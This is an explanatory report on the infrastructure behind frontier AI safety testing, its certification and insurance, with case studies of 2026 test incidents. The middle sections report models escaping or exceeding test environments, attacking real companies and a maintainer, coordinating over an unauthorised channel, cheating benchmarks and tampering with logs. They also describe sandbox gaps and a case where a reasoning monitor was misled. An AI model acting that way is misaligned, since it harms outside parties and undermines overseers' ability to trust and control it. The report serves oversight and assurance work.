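# Certification, insurance and standards for the infrastructure behind AI safety assurance

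## What is the infrastructure of AI safety assurance, and what could be certified or insured?

Assurance infrastructure is the environments, tools, data and organisations that people use to test and safeguard AI systems. It matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because developers and governments rely on test results when they judge whether such a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a safety claim. For example, confidence that a model cannot break into a well-defended company network depends partly on the model, and partly on the computers where the test ran, the software that gave the model its tasks, and the person or program that scored the result. If the scoring program has a bug, the claim may be false even though everyone reported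 honestly.

An evaluator is an organisation that tests AI systems or audits their developers. Developers test their own models, and a small group of third-party evaluators also tests them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private evaluators, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) among the government ones.

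### One test from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a new model can break into a network by itself. A fault in the test undermines a different claim depending on which part it is in.

| Step | Component | Who usually runs it | Claim that fails if it is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model version and the connection to it | Developer | The evaluator tested the right model, with its abilities switched on |
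| Isolation | Test environment, or sandbox | Developer or third-party evaluator | The test touched nothing outside it |
| Running the model | Test harness | Evaluator, often with open-source software | The model had a fair chance to show what it can do |
| Tasks | Task set | Evaluator or outside specialists | Results on the tasks carry over to real attacks |
| Scoring | Grader | Evaluator | The score matches what the model did |
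| Recording | Logs | Evaluator | Someone else can check what happened |
| Reporting | Written report | Evaluator or developer | Readers know the conditions behind the score |
| Release | The developer's risk process | Developer | The evidence justifies the decision |

The public version of a model usually refuses dangerous requests, but a refusal doesn't show that the model is incapable of fulfilling them. Developers therefore often give evaluators versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI does some of its testing this way and has completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read answers, and with white-box access they can also examine the model's internal computations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues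 that black-box testing cannot reliably detect a suppressed capability, and that developers withhold deeper access to protect trade secrets. If an evaluator with black-box access fails to make a model do something harmful, the result shows only that this evaluator could not make it do so. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible.

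The next component is the test environment, the isolated computers and networks in which the evaluator tests the model. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, describes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model may use and whether it may run code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to the host machine, and network isolation controls which outside systems it can reach. The toolkit offers containers for ordinary work and virtual machines for high-risk tests. Containers share the kernel, or core, of the host's operating system, whereas a virtual machine runs its own, so a model has to get past one more barrier to escape.

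The word "sandboxed" covers a wide range of settings, as METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* shows in documenting Hawk, the organization's test platform. Hawk's production sandbox has no internet access unless someone grants it, but at the platform's standard level, some parts of a test have no separate kernel unless the evaluator or operator asks for one. A short list of permitted websites also leaves a gap, because a request to a permitted site can carry data out in its address. A containment failure occurs when a model acts on systems outside the intended environment. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported one in which models in an OpenAI test had accessed Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work.

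The test harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, limits it, and records what it does. The model writes a request, such as to scan a machine for open ports. The harness sends the command into the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next request. In Inspect, AISI's open-source harness, the main program runs outside the sandbox, so every action inside begins with a command from outside. METR uses the same division and keeps the passwords for the model provider's service outside the sandbox. This protects the harness only as long as nothing inside the sandbox can attack it through the channel between them. AISI was already considering such attacks in 2025.

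Harness quality also changes the score. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote in July 2026 that a well-engineered harness can matter as much to capability as the underlying model, and AISI found that raising the cap on computing power for an agent (a model that takes actions with tools) changes its measured capability. A poorly built harness or a low cap on computing power can make a dangerous model look harmless. This is a measurement failure, meaning that the test's score does not show what people think it shows.

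Task sets can also mislead in a less obvious way, by not matching what the evaluator wants to measure. Inspect's companion library offers more than 200 ready-made tests, which saves evaluators work but can lead them to pick a test without thinking about its purpose. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first best-practice guidance from an international network of government institutes, completed in 2026, which advises evaluators to define their objective carefully and choose a benchmark that suits it. A model might solve every puzzle in a set of small, deliberately vulnerable programs and still fail against a live network that defenders are monitoring. It could also fail the puzzles but succeed against the network, if the puzzles need a trick that real attacks do not.

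For a break-in task, the grader can be a simple program that checks whether the model found a secret string on the target machine. Open-ended work needs a person or a second model as judge. In its lessons from an agent-testing exercise, AISI advises evaluators to stress-test the judge model's instructions and to score the agent's steps as well as the outcome. The answers also need protection, because a model that can read them may earn a perfect score without having the skill being tested. Hawk can isolate the container that holds hidden tests from all network traffic.

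Logs let someone reconstruct all this later, but they aren't always available. Hawk normally sends a strictly isolated sandbox's web requests through a proxy, an intermediary program that can record them. If the evaluator gives certain kinds of sandbox access to the whole internet, however, the traffic bypasses the proxy, and METR warns that there is no request log. The evaluator would then lack the most useful record for showing that the model stayed within bounds.

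The evaluation report turns the score into a claim. Bengio and colleagues want it to document the system version, the environment, the task specification, the success criteria, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to a real risk. Those assumptions are the easiest item to leave out and probably the one a reader most needs. Some secrecy is still reasonable, because publishing a cyber test in full could help attackers or let the answers leak into training data.

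Then the developer decides whether to release the model. A good result from an outside evaluator is one input to that decision and has no legal force of its own. techUK (2024), a British technology trade body, reported that AISI meant its early tests as early warnings of harm, not as certification that a model was safe, and that AISI was not a regulator.

### The rest of the stack

A working test needs more than a harness and a sandbox. In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems behind its own evaluations, which divides them into five layers:

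- Evaluate is the testing framework, built around Inspect.
- Isolate is the sandboxing, with containment matched to the risk of the work.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, and gives the organisation an audit trail and control of costs.
- Run is the researcher's working platform: the machine, the data and the computing power.
- Scale supplies the supercomputer capacity to host the largest models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public.

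Only the top two layers look like "the test" to an outsider, but a badly configured research platform in the Run layer could expose a sandbox that is itself sound. An inspector who checked only the sandbox software would miss this fault. AISI's engineers have used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in their own platform.

The tools are also widely shared. METR built its cloud platform on Inspect, Apollo Research moved all its new evaluations to Inspect after a three-month trial, and AISI has helped METR, Apollo and CAISI adopt its sandboxing tools. Sharing saves each team from building its own version, which would probably be worse. It also means that a serious flaw in Inspect could weaken the results of several leading evaluators at once, and that they could all benefit from a single careful review.

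### Safeguards after release

After testing, a developer may release a model that it knows is capable of harm, arguing that safeguards will block misuse. The safety claim then depends on those safeguards, so they are part of the assurance infrastructure. A monitor watches a model's activity and flags or stops unwanted behaviour. A classifier, often part of a monitor, sorts requests or answers into permitted and forbidden. Access controls limit who can use a capability, or what an agent can reach. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has put most of its engineering effort on agent containment into access controls such as sandboxes and virtual machines, and found many of its most surprising security failures in them.

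These tools make attacks harder, but they give a safety claim only limited support. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI products. External filters also do little for a model with public weights, since anyone who downloads it can switch them off. Government evaluators test safeguards as well as models. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weak points in their safeguards.

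### What a certificate can be about

A greengrocer's scale illustrates the main terms used in certification. A standard is an agreed document of requirements or methods, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A standard for scales sets how far the reading may differ from the true weight. A calibration laboratory places reference weights on the scale and measures the error. If the error is small enough, a third party can issue a certificate, a formal statement that the scale meets the standard. The laboratory's reference weights could be wrong, so an accreditation body examines the laboratory and formally recognises it as competent and impartial. An audit is an examination in which someone compares records and practice with stated criteria and writes down the findings, before a decision is made to certify or accredit.

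In AI, the word "audit" is less settled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a check on a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, and reserves "assurance" for work that also covers how the system was built. Others call both an audit. The paper also notes that standard ways of training and accrediting AI auditors are still at an early stage.

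Somebody might certify any of five things connected with a greengrocer's shop: the tomatoes, the shop's procedures for handling food, the scale, the laboratory that calibrates the scale, and the technician who does the work. Each has a counterpart in frontier AI.

A product certificate would cover one version of a particular AI system. A management-system certificate covers how a company sets policies, assigns responsibility and handles risk. A company can deserve this certificate even if one of its models misbehaves, and *AI Sandboxes* (2026) similarly observes that an organisational audit need not cover a product's untested behaviour. Recognition of an evaluating organisation concerns its competence and impartiality. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes today's evaluators as dependent on the goodwill of the companies they assess, which makes impartiality a current concern. A personal certificate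 shows that an individual tester has the required training or has passed an exam.

The remaining object to certify is the tool or environment, the counterpart of the scale. A certificate might state that a given sandbox, configured in a given way, keeps a model away from outside systems, or that a given grader scores correctly within a known margin of error. The related engineering term, tool qualification, means showing that a software tool can be relied on for a stated safety task. None of the other four certificates can replace this one, because a competent, honest evaluator with a badly configured sandbox will still have containment failures.

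Some designers of test systems have begun to write such requirements down. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) describes open-source software for the European Union's regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision. The software's requirements include letting the authority inspect the assessment infrastructure itself and ensuring that no single person holds every privilege. They also treat the sandbox as a high-value target for attackers, because it brings together connections to models, test data and evidence of compliance.

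### What an insurer would sell

Insurance can pay for harm that tests and safeguards fail to prevent. In an invented example, an evaluator pays a premium of $200,000 a year for a policy with a limit of $10 million, the most the insurer will pay. If the insurer puts the chance of a full $10 million claim at 1% a year and ignores smaller claims, its expected cost is 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 a year. The rest of the premium covers the insurer's expenses and profit, and the possibility that the 1% estimate is wrong.

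If a model escapes during a test and damages another company's servers, the evaluator's own costs, such as rebuilding its systems and losing a month of work, are first-party losses. The damages it owes the other company are a third-party loss. If the policy covers third-party losses up to $10 million and the other company wins $30 million, the insurer pays $10 million and the evaluator pays the remaining $20 million. The evaluator pays the full $30 million if an exclusion applies, which is a clause that removes a type of loss, such as damage from a cyberattack, from the cover. Claims from a measurement failure would reach the insurer more slowly, because a developer might release a model relying on a wrong score, and people harmed by the model might sue the evaluator years later.

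Insurers buy reinsurance so that one huge claim does not ruin them. Another company takes on part of their risk in return for part of the premium. Large claims are most troublesome when they arrive together, as in a correlated loss, where a single cause affects many policyholders at once. A flaw in a harness that several evaluators share could cause such a loss.

Standards, certificates and insurance could support one another. A standard for test environments would define good practice, for example by requiring cyber tests to run on virtual machines with no route to the internet. A certificate would give the insurer independent evidence that the evaluator follows the standard. The insurer could then price the remaining risk, charging less where the evidence is good or refusing cover where there is none. Insurance claims would show which precautions had failed, and the standard's writers could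 tighten it.

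## How have AI test environments and tests failed?

A containment failure can harm people who have no part in the test, whereas a measurement failure harms whoever later relies on the score. Either can happen without the other. A model might break into a stranger's server while the test still measures its hacking ability accurately, or it might stay inside its sandbox and get full marks by reading the answers.

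Both kinds of failure came to light in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed containment failures within about three weeks in July and August. Several of these failures happened in environments belonging to Irregular, an Israeli company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models for their developers.

| Case | Main fault | Who found it | How long it went unnoticed | Outsiders affected | What changed |
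|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Anthropic, in old records | About three months for the April runs, seven for a January run | Three organisations at first count, more after a fourth incident | Pause of several weeks, live blocking, rules for outside testers |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Irregular | No public date | One website | Irregular paused and repaired the tests |
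| Meta model at Irregular | Misconfiguration | No public account | No public date | One unnamed company | Irregular began strengthening its agent tests |
| OpenAI's internal test | Unknown software flaw | Hugging Face, independently of OpenAI | Related behaviour began in May, the breach came in July | Hugging Face and other outside services | Tighter networks, more monitoring, training without live internet |
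| AISI's own test | Internet access granted on purpose | AISI's security team | Up to three days | Real people targeted, no harm found | Pause of about two months, tighter access, live monitoring |

### A connection that nobody knew was open

After OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber evaluations on 23 July. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude models had gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

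All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, broke into the real one and got access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed up for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's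 application, then stopped after its reasoning identified the target as real. All the models used basic techniques. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

The first count of incidents was too low. In a September follow-up, Anthropic (2026) explained that the AI agent it had used to search the transcripts had missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling material for METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The follow-up also reported that one of the known incidents was worse than first thought, because Opus 4.7 had deleted records as well as copying them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring,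 but it would be more convincing if something other than Claude had checked Claude's work.

Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar case on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its model had exploited a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still running when OpenAI published its account of incidents at outside testers on 4 August.

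Less is public about Meta. The company confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator gave its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness at another company. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also altered the company's internal environment. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that Google has also disclosed unwanted behaviour by its agents.

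### One supplier, several customers

Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all traced to the same issue in one evaluation scenario, according to a commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication. OpenAI's case and the Opus 4.7 case fit this account, because in both a fictional name matched a real domain. But Anthropic wrote that each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario, including one in which Claude played an employee attacking an invented company from inside.

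Both statements could be true if Irregular was using "scenario" for a shared set of machines and network settings on which it ran several stories. An Irregular spokesperson had earlier described an evaluation-environment issue common to the Meta and Anthropic cases, which supports this reading. Irregular could fix a fault confined to one exercise by changing that exercise, but a fault in the shared setup would cast doubt on every test Irregular ran on it, including those in which nothing visibly went wrong.

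On either reading, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all got the same fault from one supplier, Irregular. Each had followed the usual advice to bring in an outside tester. This gave each developer a second opinion on its model, but it did not give the three of them independent test environments. An insurer that covered all three would have faced a small correlated loss.

Sharing a test environment also helped once somebody had found the fault. Anthropic told Irregular about its cases on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. A developer with a private test environment and the same misconfiguration would have had no such warning. The SC Media commentary proposes making such warnings routine. The evaluator would record the harness version, network policy, target list and active safeguards for every run. If it later found a defect, even during another customer's test, it would have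 to tell every customer whose runs had used the faulty configuration. Without such records, the evaluator has to reconstruct months of old tests from whatever logs remain.

Irregular had no part in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, so replacing or fixing this one supplier would not have prevented the year's largest incident.

### An unknown flaw at OpenAI

During a test that OpenAI ran itself, AI models took test answers from Hugging Face's production database. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in supporting software and reached a machine that was online. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards and that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

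Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion independently and began containing it before OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI then invited in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who worked on its premises for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, so putting the agents in separate sandboxes had not stopped them from communicating. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the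 traffic at more than 70,000 messages.

The agents also attacked the test itself. According to Greenblatt's summary, they developed a universal cheat for the benchmark, ExploitGym, within four hours. They then spent days on coordinated attempts to make the scoring program accept their cheats, including attempts to tamper with logs. The incident was therefore a failure of measurement as well as containment. Someone who saw only the final scores would have been misled about how well the models could do the assigned tasks, and tampering with logs threatens the evidence needed to correct that mistake.

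Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Yet the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. The public account of that earlier period rests largely on OpenAI's own report. Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents, with an initial eight weeks that the two can extend and access to transcripts from outside the incident period.

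OpenAI promised tighter network protection, regular automated security testing and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. These measures came too late or did too little to prevent another failure in September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. It had already reduced the number of connections through which a model might get out, keeping some for services such as logging and authentication. It had also set AI agents to attack the remaining services, and they found weaknesses in almost all of them, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports.

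OpenAI's red-teaming agents also found ways out of the virtual machines that isolated them from their host, so an evaluator that chooses virtual machines over containers for a high-risk test can still have a weak barrier. OpenAI says it has disclosed and fixed these flaws. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet and built an offline collection of web pages for the models to use instead. The article also says OpenAI considers live internet unnecessary for most evaluation too.

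### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI's incident occurred while the institute was comparing two simulated networks, on which it ran seven models for a total of 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see what the models could do without them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, of which 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

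In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on human vigilance. No agent broke out of its sandbox, but this was still a containment failure because AISI had authorised attacks only on the simulated network.

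The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Ten runs in 122 is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often an agent would fail on its own, since some of the later runs might have stayed within bounds if the earlier ones had left nothing to find.

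AISI identified several faults in its own test design. It had not told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. This may push a model to try other means, but agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. The underlying fault was that AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

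The misconduct began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring of tests, and changed how it designs them. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its evaluation work.

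### Too little live monitoring

The open connection at Irregular, the software flaw at OpenAI and the deliberate access at AISI differed technically, but by the organisations' own accounts, nobody was watching closely enough while the tests ran. Anthropic acknowledged that live monitoring of its evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. General security monitoring alerted AISI after the fact, and the institute had nothing designed to follow an evaluation in progress. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

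Evaluators had removed those guardrails to measure the models' full ability, but they could have kept a monitor that only raises alarms and a block on traffic to systems outside the test, because neither has to change what the model can do. Instead, they switched off all the safeguards together, which left the least protection around the models most likely to need it.

After a pause of several weeks in its external tests, Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocks an apparent escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the conditions Anthropic also set for outside testers. They must run tests in hardened sandboxes without internet access, monitor them continuously and check whether each task is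 possible. Before a test, they must also have the model look for holes in the sandbox under close human supervision.

Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. It designed them after those incidents, so this is an easy test. A different set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 package case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and nobody as at risk. A monitor that watches network traffic does not depend on the model's own explanation.

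### Tests that gave the wrong score

Network settings can also spoil a measurement even when no one is attacked. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, used AISI's benchmark software to evaluate Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Its sandbox blocked most of the web but left the code-hosting site GitHub reachable for software maintenance. According to ComplexDiscovery, the model downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answer key, so its score on the task showed only that it could find the answers.

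In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem was neither rare nor limited to one model. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is at the intended task. It can also lead to the possibly more dangerous error of underestimating the model, if an evaluator throws out the suspicious runs and treats the model as unable to do work that cheating made unnecessary.

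METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much an estimate can depend on how cheating is scored. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It gave three figures for this model, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting cheats as successes gives a higher estimate than counting them as failures, and neither is clearly right, because it is unclear whether the model could have done those tasks without cheating. If a safety policy set a limit at 40 hours, for example, the model would be under or over it depending on a scoring rule that most readers never see.

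Other measurement failures come from faulty tasks and graders, not from misconduct by the model. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers long used to compare models' coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them and found that at least 59.4%, or about 82 problems, had flawed automatic tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the percentage does not apply to the whole set. Even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

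These errors make models look weaker than they are. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes them look stronger. The two effects may not cancel out, and they probably affect different models by different amounts.

Newer and harder benchmarks have had similar trouble. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro found problems in about 30% of its 731 tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics questions, and released a corrected version in June 2026. Expert-written questions are hard to check because few people can answer them, and an error in a question may be mistaken for a model's failure until a model is good enough to expose it. A benchmark without a published error rate may have been checked less, rather than contain fewer errors.

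### Were the models at fault, or the engineering?

Anthropic has changed its mind on this question. In July it described its incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend). That was a reasonable argument, because Anthropic had instructed Claude to attack a target and told it that the internet was out of reach, so Claude understandably mistook whatever it found for part of the exercise.

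By September, Anthropic had run experiments that made this harder to maintain. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the package transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that were shown single outputs from the incident, without the earlier context, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task and that the model had acted recklessly. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

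Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was a permitted target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a replica of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. As Anthropic points out, the replica really was a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

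In October, Anthropic did similar work on the AISI incident, replaying the attack on the open-source project from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13% (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). When AISI added statements that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, the attack rate did not fall. The comparison between models is the best evidence that the model mattered, because the situation stayed the same. A more worrying measurement failure is that Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

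There is also good evidence for the engineering explanation. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and AISI, a government institute, published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes. Both facts are difficult to reconcile with speculation by some commentators, noted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the whole episode was a stunt to advertise powerful products.

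A test environment must be safe even when the model misbehaves, because evaluators do not yet know how the model will behave. Better alignment would have made several of these incidents less likely, but evaluators cannot count on it in advance. Some of the engineering faults were also easier to find beforehand than others. A careful check of Irregular's network connections would probably have revealed the open route to the internet. The flaw at OpenAI was unknown at the time, and an inspector with a checklist would most likely have missed it.

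## Which certificates exist, and why do they rarely cover the test environment?

Five schemes come closest to certifying some part of frontier AI testing. Those with ISO/IEC in their names are based on standards that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish jointly. CREST is a non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms. The AI Verify Foundation is a subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, and ANAB is a US accreditation body.

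| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | Evidence needed | Is the test environment, harness or grader examined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system for AI | Certifiers such as BSI, themselves under a national accreditation body | Policies, responsibilities, and records showing that the company follows them | Only as one of the company's many processes |
| CREST Security Testing of AI, August 2026 | A firm that tests the security of generative AI systems | CREST | Staff skills, methods, quality controls, tooling, support for findings | Tooling in general, with no announced check of isolation or grader accuracy |
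| AI Tester Accreditation Programme, planned for the third quarter of 2026 | A firm that tests generative AI applications | AI Verify Foundation | Proof of specific testing skills, track record, finances, capacity | Not a named criterion |
| Accreditation of NVIDIA's Halos lab to ISO/IEC 17020, June 2026 | An inspection programme for robots and other physical AI | ANAB | Competence, consistency and impartiality | Not for frontier models |
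| ISO/IEC 17025 | A laboratory's competence in listed tests | National accreditation bodies | Management system, staff, calibrated equipment, validated methods | Yes, for the tests on the laboratory's list |

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines the machines least directly. UKAS, the UK's accreditation service, assesses certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and BSI announced in November 2025 that it was the first certifier UKAS had approved for ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2025). UKAS checks BSI, BSI checks the developer, and the developer checks its own sandbox. An auditor might confirm that the developer has a procedure for reviewing network access and that the right manager signed the last review. If that review missed an open route from the sandbox to the internet, the developer can still keep its certificate.

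CREST's scheme is closer, because it accredits firms that run security tests for other companies. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, lists tooling and quality controls among the things assessors examine. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* describes a broad scope for the tests, from prompts and data sources to memory, tools and connected systems, but all of these belong to the customer. The scheme covers the tester's own machines only under tooling, and neither article mentions a check that they are isolated. Applicants must also hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) or apply for it at the same time. A separate module from July, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, covers how such firms use AI in their own work.

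Singapore's scheme has a similar gap. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says assessors will compare a firm's claimed testing services with guidelines such as a government starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Accreditation will last 12 months and will not guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe. A minister announced the programme on 18 May, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), and at the end of August the foundation still listed it as expected. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) lists healthcare, finance and hiring among the intended fields, so accredited firms will more typically test a hospital's chatbot than a frontier model that can find unknown software flaws.

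NVIDIA's lab inspects systems that other companies build on NVIDIA's own safety platform. ANAB (2026) contrasts the physical AI in such systems with generative AI, which works mostly in digital settings. The accreditation is a useful precedent for checking the organisation that carries out an AI safety assessment, but it does not directly apply to sandboxes for frontier models.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the best fit. KOLAS, South Korea's accreditation body, applies it by having qualified assessors examine a laboratory's management system and its technical competence in particular fields, according to KOLAS's *Testing Laboratories*. The laboratory can issue accredited reports only within those fields. The standard also covers equipment calibration, method validation and data integrity, according to *ISO/IEC 17025 Accredited Testing Laboratory Services*, a page from the commercial testing company Infinita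 Lab. For an AI evaluator, the equipment would include the sandbox and harness, and the methods would include the tasks and the grader.

We searched for frontier AI evaluators with ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation and found none. The nearest case is a laboratory at a Polish institute for AI and cybersecurity, which holds the Polish Centre for Accreditation's *Accreditation Certificate of Testing Laboratory* (2025). A separate document lists the accredited tests, so neither the certificate nor the institute's name shows whether the laboratory tests AI models.

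Test equipment could fit into existing parts of the accreditation system. *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, from the French accreditation body Cofrac, lists further standards for inspection, reference materials, product certification, and proficiency testing, in which several laboratories receive the same sample and compare their results. An assessor could treat a sandbox as a product or as laboratory equipment. Either way, someone would have to write requirements for AI test equipment, and there would have to be demand for an assessment.

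### Is the science too young?

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that the science was too new for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. Its testers could not tell how close they had come to a model's full ability, or how far a quick automated test could replace weeks of work by human experts. The institute warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, partly because the graders make mistakes.

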